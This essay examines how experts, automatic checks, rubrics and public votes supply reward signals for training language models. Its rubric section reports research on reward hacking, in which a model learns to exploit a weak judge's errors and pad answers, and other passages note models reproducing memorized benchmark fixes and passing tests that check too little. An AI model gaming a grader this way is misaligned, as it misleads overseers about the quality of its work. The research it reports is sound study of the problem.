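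Pass rates can also mislead. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists tasks that looked hard only because a website would not load or the time limit was too strict, and others that looked easy because the question gave away the answer. Reflection discarded any command-line task that a strong model failed in all of a set number of attempts, while admitting that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible. It probably threw away some good tasks. A blind attempt by an expert could have saved them, but paying for such attempts is hard to justify when a company has several million candidates to sort through.

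### How far an expert's hour goes

Suppose an expert spends ten hours on a task, as in Foody's example, and a developer uses it for 64 rollouts in each of five training runs. That comes to less than two minutes of expert time for each of the 320 scored attempts. Five runs may be an overestimate. If the developer uses the task for only one group of 64 rollouts, the figure is about nine minutes.

Reflection's figures fall between these. Its training produced more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks from a pool of nearly one million tasks, or roughly 100 per task if spread evenly. If experts had spent ten hours on each task, that would be six minutes of their time per attempt. The real figure must have been far lower, since Reflection generated many of the tasks by machine and took others from public collections. Even the *BankerToolBench* tasks, at 57 hours each, would need only about 11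 minutes of human time per attempt over 320 attempts, which is hardly enough for a banker to check a workbook against 150 criteria.

A result reported by Foody suggests that a modest amount of expert work can improve a model substantially. After Mercor trained an open model, GLM 4.7, on 1,800 tasks, its score on corporate law rose from 4.7 to 26.6 per cent. If each task took ten hours of expert work, the total would be 18,000 hours, or about nine people working for a year. Foody was speaking to potential customers and did not explain how Mercor had kept the test tasks separate from the training tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

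### Retirement and replacement

Experts have to replace tasks as the model improves, and the calculation that makes human work look almost negligible leaves this out. One person Barber and Denain interviewed said that a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time. The advantage formula doesn't require this, because at 70 per cent almost every group still contains both passes and failures. But the model has less left to learn from the task, and the same amount of computing may achieve more on a harder one.

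A model can reach that point within a single run. Reflection's model reliably solved about 10 per cent of the competitive programming problems in the pool when training began, and about 70 per cent by the end. The company introduced a harder set of software tasks when the run was 83 per cent complete. Over a longer period, whole types of task become obsolete. Erdil says that about a year earlier, developers could still train models on precise lists of requirements, often graded with tests copied from public code. Models now follow such lists too well for this to work, so tasks have to leave more for the model to figure out.

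Experts must therefore keep writing tasks, and harder ones generally take longer to write. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody said that builders need to start on tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. If an expert had to complete a 100-hour task to produce the reference solution, the human time per attempt in the earlier illustration would rise from under two minutes to about 19 minutes. For a 1,000-hour task, it would be more than three hours. These figures are upper limits, since experts will no doubt use models to do much of the work. Still, the human time per attempt depends on how long the task takes as well as how often a developer reuses it, and tasks are getting longer.

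The software stays useful longer than the tasks do. Barber and Denain report that one copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, developers buy a copy of a website once and reuse it for later models. Spread over 200 tasks, a $20,000 copy adds $100 to the cost of each, and a $300,000 copy of a complex product adds $1,500. Developers also save the rollouts from a run and reuse them in other stages of training.

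Recording experts while they do their ordinary jobs avoids having to write instructions. In 2025, The Information reported that some AI researchers were recording their work in the hope that future models would learn to do their jobs. Such recordings could include every meeting an organisation holds and every decision its staff make on a computer. Scale sells similar recordings of professionals using office programs. Recording takes little of the expert's time, and it can capture projects that last for months, which are the hardest to turn into tasks.

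A recording shows what one researcher did, but it doesn't include a grader that could score a model that tries something else. This makes it better suited to supervised fine-tuning, which Barber and Denain's interviewees consider more practical than RL when good examples are easy to get but reliable graders are not. To use a recorded research project for RL, a developer would still need someone who understands the research well enough to decide which other results would count as success.

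## Automatic checks and expert rubrics as sources of reward

In some fields, success is easy to define. A competition mathematics problem usually has a single number as its answer, and once someone has worked it out, a program can check millions of attempts against it at almost no cost. With a verifiable reward of this kind, nobody has to judge each attempt, but people still have to choose the problem, supply the answer or write the test, and notice if either is wrong. How much labour the check saves depends on how hard those jobs are, which varies widely between fields.

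### Training on correct answers alone

*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an earlier family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards its name. The method keeps the RL step that OpenAI used in 2022 but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer. The Allen Institute used it after preference tuning, on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.

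The Chinese developer DeepSeek soon tried the method almost entirely on its own. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model that had only learned to predict text. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that imitating human reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The model had to write out its reasoning and then its answer. It earned reward for a correct answer and for following this format, but the reasoning itself was not scored.

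During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent when Guo and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. DeepSeek's first account of the work put the single-answer score at 71.0 per cent, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats that figure. The model's responses also grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches, although no one had shown it how.

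R1-Zero learned this without human-written reasoning examples in post-training, but its base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing, which must have included many worked solutions. The training problems also needed known answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the ability was largely latent in the base model, and that bringing it out takes hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. The environment start-ups sell hard questions and reliable verifiers, so the result changes what developers need from people more than it removes that need.

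R1-Zero had weaknesses too. It was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. For R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples, more supervised fine-tuning, and a further round of RL that also rewarded answers people would prefer. Guo and colleagues report scores for both models:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
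| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

The extra stages hardly changed the mathematics score and lowered the science score a little, but they made the model much more useful in conversation. R1-Zero was poor at following instructions, even though a program can check that skill too, because DeepSeek had not trained it on such tasks. A check only helps if someone builds tasks around it. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists other side effects of this kind of training. For example, models become less willing to admit that they don't know, and their confidence becomes a worse guide to whether they are right.

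### Mathematics in late 2026

Mathematics shows how much a model can improve with a good check. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and its hardest tier, Tier 4, is research-level. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression, and scores one point if the answer is correct.

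In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of Tier 4. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no model had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The corrections can explain only part of the gain. Epoch AI had corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, but even with credit for all 19, the best model of 2025 would have solved fewer than half of the 50.

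Problems like these must have a single answer that someone already knows. Most research mathematics consists of proofs, which used to need a human referee. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a program check every step. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). OpenAI cautioned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

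Lean reduces the need for people further than an answer key does, because nobody has to know the solution in advance and a model can practise on open problems. But someone still has to decide which theorems are worth proving and check that each formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, since Lean also accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement. Mathematicians are also using models in their own work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25 per cent of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 per cent in April, and that 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution.

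### When the check is wrong

An automatic check can replace a judge only if it is right, and audits in 2026 found that many widely used ones weren't. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a corrected set in June that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A model that solved one of the faulty problems might have scored zero because its answer didn't match the mathematicians' incorrect one.

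Software tests can be faulty in more ways than answer keys can. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older collection and keeping the sound ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

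They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests require details that the instruction doesn't specify. One set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests cover features that aren't in the instruction. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

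A faulty test can also reward memorization. SWE-bench tasks come from public code, and every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or parts of the problem text for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. In one, the tests required an option that the instructions did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included information about that option from the software's later release notes.

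OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, frontier models' pass rate on the set's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each of these several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

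If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80 per cent of the whole set must be passing some broken ones, equal to at least a tenth of the set. In those cases the test may have accepted incomplete work, or the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the instruction left out.

These tasks measure models instead of training them, but training tasks may well be worse, since developers pay less for each one. In training, a wrong answer key does little damage. It usually makes every rollout fail, and the update rule uses only differences between rollouts, so the developer just wastes some computing. A test that checks too little is more harmful because it gives full marks to incomplete work, which training then reinforces. People and AI agents differed most on this fault in the SWE-bench Pro audit. The engineers found it in 9.4 per cent of the tasks, more than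 any other fault, while the agents' review found it in 4.1 per cent.

People are therefore still better at finding the faults that matter most for training, though this doesn't take many people. If each review took an hour, which is only a guess, one engineer could review all 286 tasks five times, 1,430 reviews in total, in less than a year. Adding reviewers doesn't guarantee a sound set, since three engineers had already reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI says that models now make it practical to inspect tasks in a depth that used to cost too much, but it still wants experienced developers to write the next generation of tests. Repairing faulty tasks also takes expertise. The software audits didn't include repairs, whereas Epoch AI corrected most of the faulty mathematics problems.

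### Turning expert judgement into a score

Few automatic checks exist for medical advice or a legal memorandum, so developers use rubrics. The score is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that allows for negative criteria, which describe things an answer should avoid:

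score = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ total of all weights,

where the negative weights count as positive numbers. Suppose that a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a two-month-old baby with a fever, and that a doctor has written four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the baby needs medical care the same day | 5 | met | met |
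| Asks about feeding, breathing and alertness | 3 | not met | met |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | 2 | met | met |
| Suggests giving aspirin | −5 | avoided | not avoided |

The weights total 15. Answer A scores (5 + 2 + 5) ÷ 15 = 0.80, while answer B scores (5 + 3 + 2) ÷ 15 = 0.67. Training would favour A, which is right because aspirin can be dangerous for babies. But if the doctor had given the aspirin criterion a weight of only −2, A would score 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 and B would score 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83. Training would then favour the answer that recommends aspirin. Part of the expert's work is deciding how much each criterion matters, and a small misjudgement can change which answer training favours.

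A verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. Most rubrics need a model to judge whether the answer meets each criterion, which adds a source of error.

HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, shows how much expert work a large set of rubrics takes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations across 26 specialties. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* explains that the conversations came partly from models and partly from people trying to expose weaknesses. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. That is about 19 conversations and 185 criteria per doctor, a substantial but not enormous amount of work. Once the rubrics exist, GPT-4.1 can apply them to any number of answers.

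OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors on whether an answer met a criterion about as often as doctors agreed with each other. This supports using GPT-4.1 as a judge, but the doctors often disagreed, so no judge could match them all. A model with a good average score can also give dangerous answers. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that HealthBench performance drops by a third in the worst case, and that models remain unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

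### Who has to write the rubric

The same kind of rubric can provide the reward in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. Language models wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on rewards from a judge that gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10. Rubrics raised scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on a multiple-choice science test, relative to the simpler method's scores. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than a rubric for each question because it missed what the question required.

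Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether doctors had to write the rubrics. They trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions with different sources of reward and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no RL | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
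| Rubric by a model, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by doctors | 34.8% |

A model wrote rubrics that worked about as well for training as the doctors' own when it had a good answer to work from, but its rubrics were noticeably worse when it didn't. Experts may therefore need to write only a good answer, which a doctor can probably produce faster than a list of weighted criteria. Stronger models wrote some of the reference answers in the larger training sets, so people may not be needed for every answer either. Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale, which sells expert labour, so they had no commercial reason to find that models can write rubrics as well as doctors.

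In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that people still wrote most rubrics. They thought model-written rubrics had considerable potential, and some start-ups were already working on them.

### How models game a rubric

The HealthBench gains warrant some caution because GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, served as the judge both in training and in the final test. A model trained against a weak judge may learn what that judge overlooks. Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale, tested this by training a small model on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the judges' decisions.

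Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with this panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria, and the stronger judge agreed on 92 per cent. The weaker judge's mistakes became more common as training went on. At each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and counted how many the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the stronger judge. RL reinforces answers that benefit from a judge's errors because they score higher than honest answers of the same quality.

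The damage also appeared on HealthBench, which neither judge had used in training. The model trained with the weak judge peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward was still rising. Both judges made the same kinds of simple mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a point without stating it, or was merely on the right subject.

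A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The rubrics in this experiment had no negative weights, and many of their criteria asked only whether an answer contained something, so the model could get a higher reward by including more. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this explanation as a hypothesis with correlational support, but it is plausible, because a rubric that lists only what a good answer should contain does little to discourage errors.

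However, catching this kind of reward hacking doesn't necessarily require experts. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores stopped improving, so a developer could use it to decide when to end training. Measuring the gap requires neither a panel nor a person, but it can't reveal that the doctor left a criterion out of the rubric.

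### Experts as the judges

Having experts compare whole answers avoids the gaps in a rubric, but at a much higher price per attempt. OpenAI does this in GDPval, a test with more than 1,000 tasks, such as preparing a tax return or a set of slides, from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience helped to write the tasks. An expert chooses between a model's work and a human professional's without a list of criteria. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that GPT-5.2 had the best score, with experts rating its work as equal to or better than the professional's in about 71 per cent of cases. OpenAI and its rivals have released several stronger models since.

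OpenAI calls this way of testing "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". It would be far too expensive for RL. If an expert needed half an hour to assess each attempt, a group of 64 rollouts would take 32 hours, about three times as long as writing one of Mercor's ten-hour tasks. Foody said some developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month. Assessing one such group per task would take 1.6 million hours of expert time, nearly twice what all of Mercor's experts worked in an average month of the second quarter of 2026. Developers can use experts as judges for testing, but for training at this scale they need a substitute that costs almost nothing per attempt.

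### Does easy checking mean easy training?

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, makes a general claim about this. The easier it is to verify solutions to a task, he argues, the easier it is to train AI to do the task, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Training works best, on his account, when:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
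- checking one takes seconds
- many checks can run at the same time
- the result of the check closely tracks quality
- solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed

Wei adds that work done in advance can make a task easier to check. An answer key does this for a mathematics problem, and a good set of tests does it for a program. Developers buy essentially this kind of work from experts. A rubric makes checking an answer fast and lets thousands of checks run in parallel, but it can't resolve disagreements among doctors, and, as Mahmoud and colleagues found, its score may not closely track quality.

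Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most benchmarks are easy to check. But Wei also notes that benchmarks that are hard to check seldom become popular. Researchers would therefore have little record of progress on hard-to-check tasks even if models had improved at them just as fast.

The results from 2026 are better evidence for the claim because they came after it. Wei published it in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath's Tier 4. The near-perfect score that followed is what he would have predicted, and so is the rapid rise on SWE-bench Pro, even allowing for its broken tasks. Progress on chat quality fits the claim less well. Ordinary conversation has no correct answer to check, yet DeepSeek raised R1's AlpacaEval score from 24.7 to 87.6 with help from a reward model, which is a learned approximation of people's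 preferences.

A task can also be easy to check and still hard for models. Mechanize, the environment start-up, gives models 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The console always produces the same images from the same game and button presses, so a grader can compare every frame a model's program produces with the same frame from a reliable copy. The models can also use that copy while they work. But most only check that a game starts, and none plays one, so their programs tend to work at first and go wrong once play begins.

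Wei could reply, perhaps rightly, that his claim is about how easily a model can be trained, and that training on such tasks would soon solve the problem. But his list covers only the time it takes to check an attempt, not the time it takes to make one. If an attempt takes 24 hours, a developer can learn much less from each day of training, however fast the check is.

### Research that only its authors could grade

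Open-ended research is a harder test, because a good paper has no answer key and judging one can take days. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when changes in tabular data make a model unreliable. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and additional funds for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

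Before the experiment, Kirgis et al. surveyed 11 colleagues, and 9 expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Instead, the agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two finished papers. Kirgis et al. rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

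The agents' judgement was the problem. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents dropped these ideas after small, weak experiments and settled for negative results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the research.

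This fits Wei's claim fairly well. Models have had plenty of training in engineering because a program either runs or fails, whereas no automatic check can detect that a model has abandoned a good idea too soon. But the agents also failed at things that a program could easily check. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without review, and the agents ignored explicit instructions on how long to explore and how often to seek reviews. Developers don't necessarily train models on every check that is possible. R1-Zero's poor score for following instructions has a similar explanation. Such checks may also matter little when they make up a tiny part of a six-day project.

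Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test some of the stronger models that have appeared since. They also point out that nobody outside the developers knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of it consists of improving a number that a program can measure, models could speed up capability work a great deal without writing a paper that these reviewers would accept.

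Training a model on research of this kind would require a much cheaper reviewer than a human expert. Sixty-four attempts at one question could cost up to $192,000 in model use alone, and someone who had spent months on the question would have to read all 64 papers. AI reviewers are the obvious substitute. The agents set one up to read their drafts, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts and never recommended acceptance. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, did recommend accepting some early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues think that a reliable AI reviewer could bring rapid progress through RL, but both papers in their study were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable. Testing whether an AI reviewer can recognise good research would require good papers as well, and experts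 would have to identify them.

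## Public preference votes and product quality

The researchers who rejected the two AI-written papers could point to what was wrong with them, but when someone asks a chatbot for a recipe or help with an awkward email, the developer mainly wants to know whether that person likes the answer. Only people's reactions can show this. Arena, a public website once called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena, collects such reactions as votes and uses them to rank models. Developers also train models on such reactions, often from users of their own products.

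### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types in any question and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, a tie, or "both are bad". Arena reveals the models' names after the vote and counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous, so a famous model doesn't benefit from its reputation. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they ask for comparisons instead of scores because it would be hard to get so many people to score answers by the same standard.

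Counting wins would be unfair to models that faced strong opponents, so Arena rates whole models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which OpenAI used in its reward model to score single answers. If models A and B have strengths a and b, the chance that a voter prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If A wins 60 per cent of its votes against B, and B wins 60 per cent against C, each gap in strength is about 0.405. A therefore leads C by 0.81 and should win 69 per cent of the time, even if Arena never shows the two together. This method needs far fewer votes, but it assumes that people's preferences fit on a single scale. If voters like A for its poetry and C for its code, the result will depend on what they ask.

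Arena reports the strengths as Elo points, a scale that comes from chess. One unit of strength equals 400 ÷ ln 10, or about 174 points. If A and B now stand for the two models' Elo scores, the formula becomes

1 / (1 + 10^−((A − B) / 400)).

The site originally used the chess method too, adjusting the scores after each vote. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, reports that the Bradley–Terry model gave much more stable ratings and precise margins of error.

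### How many votes a ranking needs

If two models are equally good and N people vote, the share that one of them wins has a standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, of 0.5 ÷ √N. For 1,000 votes that is 1.58 percentage points. Between near-equal models, one extra Elo point raises the chance of winning by only 0.144 percentage points, so the standard error in Elo points is 1.58 ÷ 0.144, or about 11. For other numbers of votes it is about 347 ÷ √N. (All this ignores ties.)

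A common rule is to treat a gap as real if it is at least two standard errors wide. On that rule, halving the gap quadruples the votes:

| Gap in Elo points | Stronger model wins | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 19,300 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,800 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 200 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 |

The table assumes that voters compare the two models directly. On Arena, most of a model's votes come from comparisons with other models, so each of the two scores has its own error. Each model then needs about twice as many votes, or 39,000 for a gap of 5 points.

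The formula agrees fairly well with the published margins. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the rankings, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as the leader at the end of November 2026, with a score of 1,527 ±10 from 4,255 votes. For that many votes, the formula gives two standard errors as 10.7 points. Gemini 4 Argon is 7 points behind, ±5, so the votes don't yet show which of the two people prefer. The tenth model is 26 points behind the leader, so voters would choose the leader over it only about 54 per cent of the time.

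The ranking is also a poor guide to the kind of capability that mathematics or programming tests measure. No OpenAI model is among the top 15 in the text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, although GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems two months earlier. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o is 101st, ahead of GPT-5 at 113th, though GPT-5 is newer and far stronger at mathematics. The gap between those two may be within the margin of error, but GPT-5's extra ability evidently did little to raise its standing with voters.

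One reason is probably that conversations on the site are short. According to Chiang and colleagues, the average conversation in early 2024 had 1.3 turns, and the average answer was 269 tokens long, or about 200 words. A vote therefore mostly records a first impression of a short answer, before the voter has tried to use it.

### Who votes and who pays

Arena's text ranking of November 2026 is based on 9,241,799 votes for 427 models. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used a public log of about 1.8 million votes through mid-August 2024. Arena has therefore gained roughly 9,000 text votes a day since then. At that rate, it would take a little over two days to separate two models 5 points apart if every vote went to that pair.

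Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, claims much larger totals in *$100M in eight months*: over 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. Angelopoulos does not say what the 82 million includes. Arena also ranks models on images, video and web design, which may explain some of the difference. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that there had been more than 10 million side-by-side evaluations.

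Voters are unpaid, but they get free use of models that would otherwise cost money, and sometimes early access to unreleased ones. The computing is inexpensive. Arena lists a median cost of 5 cents per task for Gemini 4 Carbon, so two such answers cost about 10 cents. Angelopoulos's totals work out to about nine conversations per vote. Even at 10 cents per conversation, 19,000 votes would cost about $17,000, less than the price of one of the most complex software tasks that developers buy from experts.

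Arena earns money by selling AI developers and other companies detailed analysis of how models perform with its users. LMArena (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with. UA.News reports that Arena's latest funding round raised $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation. Its annualized revenue grew from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, although The Next Web notes that this revenue is not recurring in the usual sense because customers pay for what they use. The June figure was about 5 per cent of Mercor's annualized gross revenue that month. The comparison is loose because Arena sells analysis and Mercor sells labour, but it suggests that developers spend little on public votes.

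### From preferences to a reward model

Arena's calculation gives each model one number. A reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged, so it is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs the number R. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a person chose and one they rejected. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave up to 36 pairs per prompt.

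For each pair, the reward model's penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to the person's choice. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the other, p is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the penalty is 2.13. Training lowers the total penalty, and the pairs that the reward model gets wrong change its weights most. Over thousands of pairs, it learns to give higher scores to what the raters tended to like, such as clear steps or a friendly tone, whether or not anyone could have written these preferences down as a rubric.

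RL then rewards the chatbot for answers with a high R. Pushed too far, this has the same problem as a weak judge applying a rubric, because the chatbot finds answers that score well for reasons no rater would approve of. OpenAI limited the damage in 2022 by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the model it had started with:

reward = R − β × ln(p_new ÷ p_start).

Here p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model give to the answer, and β sets how strict the penalty is. A strict penalty keeps the chatbot close to behaviour that raters have seen, but limits how much it can improve.

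A product's own users can provide similar data. Someone who clicks thumbs-up in ChatGPT judges one answer instead of choosing between two, so a reward model can compare that answer's score, R, with a threshold, t, instead of another answer's score. The chance of a thumbs-up is then 1 / (1 + e^−(R − t)), where t is the score at which half of raters approve. These ratings are almost free and concern real customers' questions, but most people never click, and those who do may want different things from those who don't. A developer can also do without ratings by giving two versions of a model to random groups of users and seeing which group comes back more.

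Developers can also use a model in place of human raters. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes GPT-4 as a cheap way to approximate human preferences, but developers can only find out how good the approximation is by asking people.

### Voters who become harder to please

The threshold t changes over time. Chen and colleagues looked at 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions had never changed, so any change in the verdicts came from the voters, their questions or the site. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent of the total over the whole period, and their share for a given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that drew many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose for every pair, and the overall share rose from 15.5 per cent to 23.3 per cent.

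A shift among voters from patient enthusiasts to sceptics doesn't seem to explain the rise, since Chen and colleagues found a similar rise of 1.90 points a month when they followed the same voters, although they could identify them only by network address. Harder questions don't seem to explain it either, since the rise also appeared on easy English prompts. The most likely explanation is that people had become used to better models. An average model of August 2024 would score about 78 per cent against an average model of May 2023, a lead of about 220 Elo points, yet voters called both answers bad slightly more often at the end of the period (20.6 per cent) than at the start (19.4 per cent).

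Comparisons were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model in a pair kept the same share of the votes that picked a winner. Developers can reuse old comparisons more safely than old thumbs-up ratings, since an answer that earned approval in 2023 might not have earned it a year later. Ratings go out of date much as training tasks do, but users keep supplying new ones through the product, whereas someone has to write each new task. Developers can also correct for the drift by having people judge a few unchanged models alongside the new ones. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

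### Testing many versions and publishing one

A high rank on Arena is good publicity, so developers have a reason to seek it for its own sake. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million votes. They found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed versions of its models on the site in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 in early 2025. A developer could see every version's score and publish only the best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

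Choosing the best score exaggerates quality even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 identical versions and 1,000 votes for each, chance alone would put the highest score about two standard errors, or 22 Elo points, above the true level. That is about the gap between first and sixth place in November 2026. The exaggeration shrinks to about 2 points if the published version gets another 9,000 votes and Arena counts them together with the first 1,000.

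The size of the effect became the main point of dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The standard error formula gives 14 points in that case, so Arena's estimate is reasonable for a gain that comes from luck alone.

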